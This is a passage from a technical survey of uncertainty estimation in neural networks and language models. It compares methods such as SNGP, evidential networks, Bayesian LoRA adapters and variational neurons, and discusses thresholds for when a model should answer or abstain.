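An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. An input unlike anything in the training data can be far from that boundary, so the classifier may give it very high confidence. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which makes uncertainty depend on distance from the training data.

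A Gaussian process is a statistical model in which nearby inputs have similar outputs and uncertainty grows with distance from known examples. In the simplest case, with a single training example and no noise, the variance at distance *d* is

Var = 1 − exp(−d²).

In a simple case with one training example, a Gaussian process's variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. SNGP replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that measures distances between hidden states.

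Those distances are useful only if different inputs have different hidden states. A classifier can discard any detail that doesn't help it choose between its classes, which may leave an unfamiliar input with almost the same hidden state as a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse. SNGP limits it by restricting the weights so that each layer scales distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, with α below 1.

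The guarantee is loose in a deep network. If α is 0.5, eleven layers together could shrink a distance to 0.0005 of its original size or stretch it to 86 times that size. The method relies on networks distorting distances much less than this worst case.

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to recognise requests for 150 services. The test also included requests outside those services, which the system should decline. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. PR-AUC measures how well the model's uncertainty identifies the out-of-scope requests.

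| Method | Calibration error | PR-AUC | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.024 | 0.757 | 10.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 0.021 | 0.799 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.013 | 0.862 | 84.5 |
| SNGP | 0.014 | 0.880 | 17.4 |

SNGP roughly matched the ensemble in about a fifth of the time. But requests outside the 150 services suit a distance-based method because they are about different subjects.

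*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested SNGP and similar one-pass methods on images that differed from the training data to varying degrees, including corrupted photographs and simulated driving scenes. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to how often the network was wrong as conditions changed. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) adds that such methods typically cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

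Distance from the training data also doesn't necessarily show whether the model knows the answer. Questions about the capitals of two countries may have very similar hidden states even if the model has learned only one of the capitals. A strangely worded sum may be far from anything in the training data and still be easy.

A later paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as complementary signals of equal importance. That fits the earlier results for Bielik, where familiarity and semantic entropy were good at detecting different problems. For a language model, distance from the training data would be more useful for flagging unfamiliar prompts than for replacing semantic entropy.

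### Evidential networks

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, tried to represent the difference between ignorance and ambiguity in a single output. Their network gives each of *K* classes an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. With S = Σ(eₖ + 1), summed over the classes, the probability of class *k* and the overall uncertainty are

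p̂ₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S and u = K/S.

With two classes, the probabilities are 0.5/0.5 whether there is no evidence or 49 units of evidence for each class, but *u* is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

The numbers eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. We can therefore treat the network as a large ensemble and apply the entropy split. Disagreement is 0.19 nats with no evidence and 0.005 nats with 49 units per class, so the output separates the two cases that semantic entropy does not distinguish. This takes one pass and almost no extra computation.

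It is difficult to train the network to give the right amount of evidence, because each training example has a correct label but no target for the amount of evidence. Sensoy and colleagues minimise the squared error of the probabilities plus their variance, and add a penalty that pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) worked out what such losses teach a network in the ideal case. For several common versions, the best output for class *k* is

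eₖ = p(k | x)/λ,

where *p*(k | x) is the true probability of the class and λ is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total evidence is always 1/λ. With two classes and λ = 0.01, *u* is 2/102, or about 0.02, for every input that the training data cover. It doesn't fall as the data grow, as epistemic uncertainty should. The developer has in effect chosen the value in advance.

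The formula also explains a criticism that at first seems to contradict this one. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, cites proofs that minimising evidential losses concentrates all the probability on a single point. This happens as λ approaches zero, because the total evidence then grows without limit. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also concludes, from theory and experiments, that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

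Defenders of evidential networks mostly cite experimental results. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which extends the approach to predicting numbers, does not guarantee high uncertainty far from the training data, but it reports many experiments in which uncertainty rose there. Shen and colleagues accept that evidential networks can do well in practice, but attribute this to their ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. The click model's designers treat the method as a heuristic and use early stopping and an extra entropy term to keep the distribution from collapsing.

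The critics have the better case on theory, so *u* is best treated as a score for ranking inputs rather than as an amount of missing knowledge. Shen and colleagues propose measuring how much networks trained on different resamples of the data disagree, then training an evidential network to reproduce that disagreement. The evidential network still needs only a single pass, but this method requires training several networks first.

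The fixed list of classes is a further obstacle for a language model. An evidential output could work for multiple-choice questions, but for open questions the network would need classes for meanings that nobody has listed in advance.

### Networks with a reject option

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, learns when to decline without estimating uncertainty as a separate quantity. One output predicts the answer, and another gives a number *g* between 0 and 1 that determines whether to accept it. The developer sets a target coverage *c*, which is the share of cases the system should answer. The main part of the loss is

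L = (Σ ℓᵢgᵢ)/(Σ gᵢ) + λ max(0, c − ḡ)².

Here ℓᵢ is the prediction loss on example *i*, and ḡ is the average of *g*. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0. Accepting all four gives an average loss of 0.575, and rejecting the last lowers it to 0.1. The second term penalizes the network for rejecting too many examples. With λ = 32, a coverage of 0.7 against a target of 0.8 adds 0.32 to the loss. A third output trains on every example, including the rejected ones, so that hard cases still shape the hidden features.

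SelectiveNet needs only one pass, but changing its target coverage, the share of cases it answers, may require retraining. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), Feng and colleagues attribute the success of SelectiveNet and similar designs mainly to better classifiers. They found that selecting cases by the classifier's own probabilities worked better than using the separate selection output.

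A language model could have a similar output, trained on whether the model's answers are correct in meaning. It would resemble the correctness probes and uncertainty heads described earlier, and a rejection would not show whether the model lacked knowledge or the question was ambiguous.

### Semantic Gaussian processes

One recent method applies a Gaussian process to a language model's sampled answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) start, as semantic entropy does, by sampling several answers to the same prompt. They then replace clustering and the entropy formula with three steps:

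1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length 1.
2. The system builds a table of the similarities between every pair of answers and computes its eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that summarise such a table.
3. A Gaussian process, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, turns the eigenvalues into a probability that the answers are correct.

In the ideal case, where two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues are the sizes of the semantic clusters. For the ten answers that fell into clusters of six, three and one, the eigenvalues would be 6, 3, 1 and seven zeros. Dividing them by ten and applying the entropy formula would give the counting estimate of 0.90 nats. Real embeddings don't fit this ideal case exactly, so the Gaussian process learns from examples which patterns go with correct answers.

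Hoche and colleagues tested the method on four models that take images as well as text, using questions about pictures and image classification. The table gives averages over the models and datasets:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.755 | 0.200 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.711 | 0.252 |
| Semantic Gaussian process | 0.788 | 0.115 |

The gain in AUROC is modest, and three of the other methods did better for one of the four models. The improvement in calibration is larger but less surprising, because the Gaussian process, unlike semantic entropy, learns from labelled examples to predict the probability of a correct answer. The method remained effective with only 200 labelled examples.

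A version trained on pooled data from several models also worked on two text models and two text datasets that it had not seen. Its AUROC there was 0.796, compared with 0.752 for semantic entropy. It had almost no advantage over the best method without this training, kernel language entropy, which measures degrees of similarity, needs no labels and scored 0.795.

The Gaussian process also gives a variance for each prediction, but this variance depends on the distance between patterns of agreement. A high variance means the pattern is unlike those in the training examples, though the question itself may be familiar to the language model. Hoche and colleagues warn against reading the variance as the language model's own uncertainty.

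The method can catch some repeated mistakes. In one test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4,058 sets of samples each repeated one answer at least ten times, and the method gave low confidence to 304 of the wrong ones. It must have relied on the remaining answers or on small differences in wording. If every answer in a set is word-for-word the same, the eigenvalues don't depend on the question, so correct and wrong sets get the same score.

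The method still has to sample a full set of answers for each new question, so it doesn't avoid the step that takes the most computation. Scoring those answers took 0.66 seconds on one dataset, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy. All the samples also come from one version of the language model, so the method doesn't measure disagreement between versions.

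## Can uncertainty be built into a language model's own computation?

An ordinary language model gives the same next-token probabilities every time it processes the same prefix. Several research groups have made that computation random, so that repeated passes give different probabilities and the differences indicate how unsure the model is. The randomness can be in the weights, in the activations inside each block, or in how the model combines its last few layers. Random weights have the most evidence, from models of up to 30 billion parameters. Tests of random activations cover only a very small network, and the evidence for randomly combining the last layers comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Nearly all these designs measure uncertainty about the next token, so they don't give semantic entropy directly.

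### Random weights

Giving every weight its own distribution takes too much memory and computation for a large language model. Most recent work leaves the original weights alone and gives a distribution only to a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix W₀, an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, contains 65,536.

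Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared the main ways of making such an adapter random. BLoB applies Blundell and colleagues' method to A, learning a mean and a standard deviation for each of its 32,768 entries. ScalaBL inserts eight random numbers between B and A, so it learns only eight standard deviations per matrix. Laplace-LoRA trains an ordinary adapter and then gives its weights the covariance

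Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where F measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights and λ comes from the prior. For a single weight with λ = 1, the variance is 0.01 if F is 99 and 1 if F is zero, so the weights that the data hardly constrain vary most. TFB also starts from a trained adapter, and searches for the largest amount of noise that keeps accuracy on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.

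Newer variants put the noise elsewhere in the adapter. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off whole rank components. *BaLoRA* (2026) varies the amount of noise with the input. Its average output equals that of an ordinary adapter, so a developer who doesn't need uncertainty estimates can merge the adapter into the original weights.

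The IVON optimizer, which Qchohi and Rossi used on small transformers, learns the distribution during training by computing the loss at randomly perturbed weights. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) explains that each weight's variance is inversely proportional to the curvature times a setting called the effective sample size, so halving that setting doubles the variance. According to *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), IVON adapters take little more computation than ordinary ones and are better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. But with both IVON and TFB, the developer partly decides how uncertain the model will look, which was also the main weakness of Monte Carlo dropout.

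### Do random adapters help?

The best results on larger models come from Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*. Their method generates both A and B from small random matrices and learns the distribution of those matrices during training. They tested it on MATH with Qwen2.5-14B and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The calibration error here is for the chain of reasoning, and accuracy is for the final answer:

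| Method | Calibration error, 14B | Accuracy, 14B | Calibration error, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.122 | 49.8% | 0.090 | 61.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.107 | 49.9% | 0.089 | 61.7% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 49.8% | 0.071 | 61.8% |
| BLoB | 0.084 | 47.2% | 0.072 | 60.4% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.058 | 51.1% | 0.063 | 61.9% |

Temperature scaling is the simplest of these methods. It divides the model's scores by one number, chosen to make the probabilities best fit held-out examples. It barely helped on MATH, but with Llama 2 7B it was better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA on two of six sets of commonsense questions. Bayesian-LoRA did better on three of four unfamiliar subjects, including law, where its calibration error was 0.165, compared with 0.227 for temperature scaling. Training Bayesian-LoRA took about 1.2 times as long as training an ordinary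 adapter, and prediction with four weight samples took 2.8 times as long.

Samplawski and colleagues report less encouraging results, although some of them also developed ScalaBL. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On another dataset, the Bayesian adapters had an advantage with little training data, but it disappeared as the data grew. They conclude that anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably use temperature scaling.

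The evidence for Bayesian adapters was stronger in active learning, where the system chooses which examples a person should label next. The Bayesian methods chose the examples on which their versions of the model disagreed most, and all but Laplace-LoRA ended up with better probabilities than the ordinary adapters. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of disagreement, because the ordinary adapters chose examples by entropy, so both the model and the selection rule differed. Still, temperature scaling can't provide disagreement, because it gives only one version of the model.

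Some evidence suggests that disagreement between weight samples tracks learning. As the number of different rules in Qchohi and Rossi's arithmetic training data rose to 256, their small transformers began to solve unfamiliar problems, and the disagreement between weight samples, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers, fell sharply.

Those experiments trained the whole network from scratch. An adapter's distribution covers much less, because every version shares the original weights W₀. If the original model learned a falsehood and the fine-tuning data don't mention the subject, the versions will probably all repeat the falsehood. Their disagreement mostly reflects what the fine-tuning data didn't settle, which may be a small part of what the model doesn't know.

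### Keeping one version for a whole answer

With random weights, as with dropout, the system should keep one version of the model for a whole answer. Suppose one version gives 1912 as the year of an event, another gives 1913, and the answer has to state the year twice. If the year already written doesn't affect the second prediction, drawing a new version at each token produces a contradiction half the time, while keeping one version avoids it.

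Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, tested this by adding a random vector after each normalization layer, a step that rescales the hidden state:

y = Norm(x) + z.

Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 46.4% when z stayed fixed for the whole response and 40.2% when z changed at every token, with the same amount of noise in both cases. Storing the fixed vectors takes less than a megabyte per response, while Yang and Zhang estimate that fixed dropout masks would take roughly 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

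The fixed vectors also made answers to open-ended prompts more varied in meaning than ordinary sampling did. That is useful for brainstorming but complicates measuring uncertainty, because Yang and Zhang set the amount of noise by hand and don't claim that it represents a true posterior. Semantic entropy computed from these answers would partly reflect the amount of noise they chose.

### Random activations

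Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, leaves the weights fixed and makes the activations random. The design keeps the transformer's attention layers and replaces the ordinary units in each feed-forward block with "variational neurons". Each neuron receives an input x and has a short memory h of its recent states. It then works as follows:

1. It computes a posterior, a bell-shaped distribution over a hidden quantity z whose mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q depend on x and h.
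2. It computes a prior, another bell-shaped distribution for z, from the memory alone. The prior is the neuron's expectation before it sees the new input.
3. It draws z = μ_q + σ_q ε, where ε is a standard normal random number.
4. A small decoder turns z into the activation that the neuron passes on.

During training, the loss includes the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. For a single number z, this is

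KL = ln(σ_p/σ_q) + [σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²]/(2σ_p²) − ½.

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the divergence is 0.17 nats. The penalty discourages a posterior that differs from the prior unless the difference improves the prediction. A well-known side effect is that a neuron can bring the penalty to zero by making the two distributions identical, in which case z contains no information about the current input beyond what was in the memory.

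Ruffenach tries to prevent this by regulating the latent energy, which is the average squared posterior mean. An extra loss term pushes each neuron's energy towards a target range, because the random path is useless when the energy is very low and unstable when it is very high. In a test on 10,000 examples, a stabilized version reduced the third layer's energy from 551 to 14, while perplexity rose only from 123.4 to 124.1. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

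To make a prediction, the network runs several times with different random draws and averages the resulting probabilities. The mutual information between the draw and the next token then measures how much the passes disagree. Ruffenach compared this network with a deterministic one of the same overall design:

| Measure | 2,000 examples, variational | 2,000 examples, deterministic | 19,925 examples, variational | 19,925 examples, deterministic |
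|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 198.3 | 255.1 | 105.3 | 119.0 |
| Next-token accuracy | 17.5% | 15.3% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Calibration error | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| Mutual information, nats | 0.183 | about 0 | 0.136 | about 0 |

The variational network predicted better than the deterministic one at both sizes, but its calibration went from better to worse than the deterministic network's with more data. It may predict better partly because its noise reduces overfitting, as dropout does. In the larger comparison, the deterministic network did best after three passes through the data and then got worse, while the variational one was still improving after five. A comparison with dropout would help show how much of the improvement in prediction comes from reduced overfitting.

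The mutual information is harder to interpret. It is zero by construction in a deterministic network, so a positive value shows only that the noise reaches the output. Ruffenach calls it an epistemic signal but doesn't test whether it is higher for wrong predictions or unfamiliar text. In the larger run, mutual information made up 2.8% of the total uncertainty.

Most of the random computation also happened in one layer. In the larger comparison, the KL divergence was 0.19 in the first layer and about 0.00001 in the second and third, so the deeper neurons had almost stopped responding to their inputs. Two other runs of about the same size suggest that the training objective doesn't favour using the deeper layers. Perplexity was 114.1 in the run with an active second layer and slightly better, at 112.4, in the run where that layer became almost inactive.

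All of this is on a tiny scale by 2026 standards. The network used frozen GPT-style embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and trained on writing prompts and stories. It is too weak to write coherent answers reliably, so measuring their semantic entropy wouldn't make sense. Ruffenach's later paper, *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026), uses the design as the basis for a controller that acts on the uncertainty.

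### Remixing the last layers

A system can also get several predictions from a finished pass through an unmodified model. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, developed such a method. For each token of a single response, it takes the hidden states h₁…h₅ from the last five layers and mixes them with random weights:

h̃ = Σ wₖhₖ, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

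The model's usual output layer turns the mixture into next-token probabilities. The method repeats this with ten sets of random weights, averages the ten distributions, and takes the entropy of the average. The mixtures differ if the predicted next token changes across the last five layers.

The method then trains a small network to read the whole sequence of these entropies and predict whether the response is semantically wrong. The label depends on how similar the response is to a reference answer. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text, on inferring people's intentions from social-media posts (MINA) and shopping data (MIND). The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

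| Method | MINA | MIND | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.578 | 0.514 | 1.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.496 | 0.525 | 6.0 |
| Remixed layers and trained readout | 0.631 | 0.548 | 1.0 |

The new method is fast, but it detects errors only a little better than guessing on MIND. Semantic entropy does no better than guessing on MINA, though it does much better on factual questions. People's intentions can be acceptably described in many ways, so varied answers about them are a poor sign of error.

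Gao and colleagues call their estimate epistemic, but it starts from the entropy of the averaged distribution, which is high both when the mixtures disagree and when they all agree that several tokens are plausible. The paper's main ablation removes parts of the trained readout one at a time but leaves the remixing in place, so the advantage over average token entropy may come entirely from the readout. The commitment problem also remains, because the ten distributions all follow the words of a response that is already written and can't show what the model would have said if it had started differently.

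### From next tokens to meanings

These designs measure uncertainty at each token, so differences in wording distort their estimates just as they distort token entropy. Suppose two adapters always answer "Paris", but one starts with "Paris" 90% of the time and "It's" 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Their disagreement about the first token is 0.37 nats, even though their answers always mean the same thing.

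Token disagreement does set an upper limit. Write V for the version, C for the meaning and Y for the text. Since the text determines the meaning,

I(V; C | x) ≤ I(V; Y | x) = Σₜ E[I(V; Yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

The average disagreement about meaning therefore can't exceed the average token disagreement summed over the answer, provided the system weights the versions at each token by how well they predicted the earlier text. In the "Paris" example, this limit is at least 0.37 nats, while the actual disagreement about meaning is zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes token disagreement among several adapters and averages it over only the most uncertain positions. This keeps routine tokens from diluting the score, but a position can still be uncertain because of wording alone.

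In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters on each of several question-answering datasets and recorded the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gave to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. For example, it commits if the adapters give one answer a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and the next most likely answer between 0.1 and 0.3.

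On TriviaQA with supporting passages, the system almost never committed when the researchers applied this rule to the first token, because one adapter had learned to write answers in lower case and the others used capitals. When they applied the same rule to meanings, the system committed and was usually right. The rule also detected errors better over meanings than over first tokens on every dataset with free-form answers.

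With Gemma 2 9B, the meaning-level score detected errors on CoQA with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.709 for semantic entropy from 16 samples. Most of that gap probably comes from fine-tuning, because the semantic entropy baseline used the model without adapters, and the entropy of the five adapters' averaged predictions already scored 0.806. The adapters' mutual information, which measures how much they disagree, scored 0.723, but it was better than entropy at detecting questions paired with the wrong passage (0.854 against 0.830). Disagreement between adapters may therefore be a better sign of unsuitable evidence than of ordinary mistakes.

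To get from tokens to meanings, Manchingal and colleagues still have to generate candidate answers, use every adapter to judge whether each pair means the same thing, and account for the answers they did not generate. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) also works with complete outputs. It uses IVON to sample versions of a model, then selects the output most similar, on average, to the others. This can improve a fine-tuned Gemma 2B, but it requires several outputs per prompt.

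Token-level uncertainty is enough when the decision is about tokens. For example, a diffusion language model has to choose which positions to fill in at each step. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averages predictions over random adapters and chooses positions according to their entropy. Deciding whether an answer is trustworthy requires measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens.

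A random variable chosen once per response could avoid part of that step. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) adapts a pretrained model into a router, which picks a hidden variable from the prompt, and a generator, which writes the response given that variable. If each value of the variable corresponded to one meaning, the entropy of the router's choice would be the semantic entropy, and no text would need to be sampled. But the variable is meant to represent a strategy for solving the problem, and two strategies can reach the same answer. Standard training also tends to make the generator ignore the variable, much as Ruffenach's deeper neurons stopped responding to their inputs, so the paper changes the training objective.

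### What a combined design would contain

The parts described so far could fit together in one model. The following design is a synthesis, not an existing system:

| Part | What it would estimate | Closest tested work |
|---|---|---|
| Several random adapters, each fixed for a whole answer | How much the model's behaviour depends on the outcome of fine-tuning | Lin and colleagues; Yang and Zhang |
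| A readout from each version's hidden state to a distribution over meanings | The semantic entropy of each version | Phillips, Wu and colleagues |
| A comparison of the readouts | Disagreement about meaning | Manchingal and colleagues, using written-out answers |
| An error head | The probability that a claim is false | Shelmanov and colleagues; Obeso and colleagues |
| Occasional sampling of full answers | A check on the readout | Farquhar and colleagues |

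The model would process the prompt once with each adapter, and the readout would predict where that version's answers would fall. Restricting the adapters to the last few layers would let all versions share the computation in the earlier layers, but the estimate would then leave out any uncertainty about what those earlier layers should do. The system would store the estimate from before the first token so that it isn't lost when the model commits to a guess. It would use the error head to detect falsehoods that every version repeats.

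Training the readout would require sampled answers from every version. If five versions each answered 4,000 prompts ten times, the developer would have 200,000 short answers and would need to group each prompt's fifty answers together. The developer would do this once per model, and again after any substantial retraining.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues' network uses the entropy H₂ because it has an exact formula, but H₂ doesn't split reliably into spread within versions and disagreement between them. If one version is certain of a single answer and another spreads its probability evenly over a hundred different ones, the average H₂ is 2.30 nats but the H₂ of the pooled answers is only 1.38, so subtracting the average from the pooled value gives negative disagreement. The chance that two answers differ in meaning avoids this problem, because pooling versions can never lower it below their average.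 If two versions give probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 to two answers with different meanings, that chance is 0.50 for the pooled answers and 0.18 within each version, which leaves 0.32 for disagreement.

The readout is the part most likely to fail. Existing readouts predict the spread of a single model's answers only moderately well, and the differences between adapters may be smaller than the readout's own errors. A readout that relied mainly on features of the question would give nearly the same output for every version, so the system would report agreement even when the versions disagreed. To test for this, one could train the readout on some adapters and check its predictions against answers sampled from others. The design would also have to outperform a single model with one probe and temperature scaling, which takes far less computation.

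## How should an uncertainty estimate decide whether to answer, think longer or abstain?

A system needs a rule to turn an uncertainty estimate into a choice. For answering or abstaining, the rule follows from how much harm a wrong answer would do. Applying it requires the probability that the answer is right, which semantic entropy doesn't give directly. Rules for thinking longer or asking the user a question are less settled, and most of the evidence for them comes from small models.

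### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability *q*, answering earns on average

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c.

Answering has a positive expected score when *q* > *c*/(1 + *c*), where *q* is the probability that the answer is right and *c* is the ratio of the penalty for an error to the gain from a right answer. If the penalty is four times the gain, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The threshold is 0.5 when *c* is 1 and 0.9 when *c* is 9. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) credits the rule to work by Chow in 1970.

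Abstaining can also have value, for example because a person takes over. If abstaining is worth *r* points, the threshold rises to (c + r)/(1 + c), which is 0.9 when *c* is 4 and *r* is 0.5.

Most tests of language models set *c* to zero, so a guess is never worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty should be 3, although the paper prints 2.

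A model's default confidence threshold for answering can be low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold would be right if the penalty for an error were 0.63 points. When the researchers told the model which threshold to use, it underweighted its confidence and became somewhat too cautious.

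### From entropy to a probability of error

Even if a model's probabilities over meanings are perfectly accurate, semantic entropy can differ between two questions whose best answers are equally likely to be right. Suppose the most likely meaning has probability 0.8. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. If ten alternatives share the 0.2 equally, the entropy is 0.96 nats. The best answer has an 80% chance of being right in both cases, but an entropy threshold of 0.7 nats would accept it in the first case and reject it in the second.

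In practice the probabilities aren't accurate, so the developer needs a calibration set of questions with known answers. The simplest method groups these questions by entropy and counts the errors in each group. If the model got 30 of 100 questions wrong when the entropy was between 0.4 and 0.6 nats, the estimated probability of error in that range is 30%. Logistic regression estimates the same probability with a smooth curve.

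A rule that uses only semantic entropy cannot separate answers that have the same entropy. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. If 12% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring the error rate below 12%, however few questions the system answers. A correctness probe gave these answers different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier. The researchers therefore combined entropy and the probe's score in a logistic regression, which generally worked better than either signal alone.

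### Risk and coverage

A threshold determines the system's coverage and its risk, which is the share of its answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from least to most uncertain, and the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. If the model gives only the first three, coverage is 30% and risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is zero. Giving the first six means 60% coverage and 17% risk, and giving all ten means 40% risk. Risk doesn't always rise with coverage. It is 25% when the model gives the first four answers, which is higher than when it gives six.

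AUROC summarises how well a score ranks answers across all thresholds, but a working system uses one threshold. Phillips and colleagues show why this matters with Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where the entropy-based methods could not get the error rate below 15% without abstaining on nearly everything. When the researchers set a threshold to meet a strict target on the calibration questions, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. Adding the correctness probe brought the results much closer to the targets. The combination didn't reliably help on the medical exam questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate.

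Even a perfect detector has to withhold some answers. If a share μ of all the answers are wrong and the target is α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* applies this to finding names in text with a target of 10%. A 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% had to abstain at least 15.6% of the time, and a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% at least 35.6%. Real detectors need more. When Obeso and colleagues' entity detector halted Llama 3.3 70B's answers, it withheld about 75% of them to reach an accuracy that a perfect detector could have reached by withholding 45%.

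### Setting the threshold from past cases

Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target error rate on the calibration set can easily lead to a higher error rate on new questions, because the choice depends partly on which questions happened to be in that set. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for turning scores into decisions with a known error rate, add a safety margin.

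Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, apply this idea to semantic entropy and similar scores. Let *n* be the number of calibration questions. Sᵢ is 1 if the threshold accepts answer *i* and 0 otherwise, and Eᵢ is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The threshold has to satisfy

(1/n) Σ Sᵢ(Eᵢ − α) + (1 − α)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.

Without the second term, this condition would require that at most a share α of the accepted answers be wrong. With 500 calibration questions, a target of 15% and 200 accepted answers, the second term lowers the permitted number of errors from 30 to 29. The condition must also hold for every stricter candidate threshold, which rules out thresholds that pass by chance. The strictest candidate must accept at least six answers, because with fewer the condition would fail even if all of them were right.

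The researchers tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With a target error rate of 15%, the average error rate was 14.3% on CoQA, where the system released 46.2% of its answers, and 13.8% on a set of medical multiple-choice questions, where it released 58.7%. A more conservative method released 6 to 7 percentage points fewer answers. The guarantee is strict only as the calibration set becomes very large. The usual proof for small sets doesn't apply because it requires the controlled quantity to move in one direction as the threshold tightens, and here rejecting a wrong answer lowers it while rejecting a right one raises it.

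The guarantee depends on future questions resembling the calibration questions. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. If a developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about drug doses, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on this kind of assumption. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that choosing which cases to answer disturbs exchangeability even if it held for the full set, so methods that calibrate a second step on the selected cases need a separate proof.

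The target also applies only to the average error rate. A system could meet a 15% target with a 5% error rate on four-fifths of its answers and 55% on the other fifth. If that fifth is all about one subject, users who ask about that subject get little protection.

### Training a model to apply the threshold

A developer can also train the model to apply the rule itself. The user states a target *p* in the prompt, and the training reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. An earlier attempt produced a model that ignored the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm.

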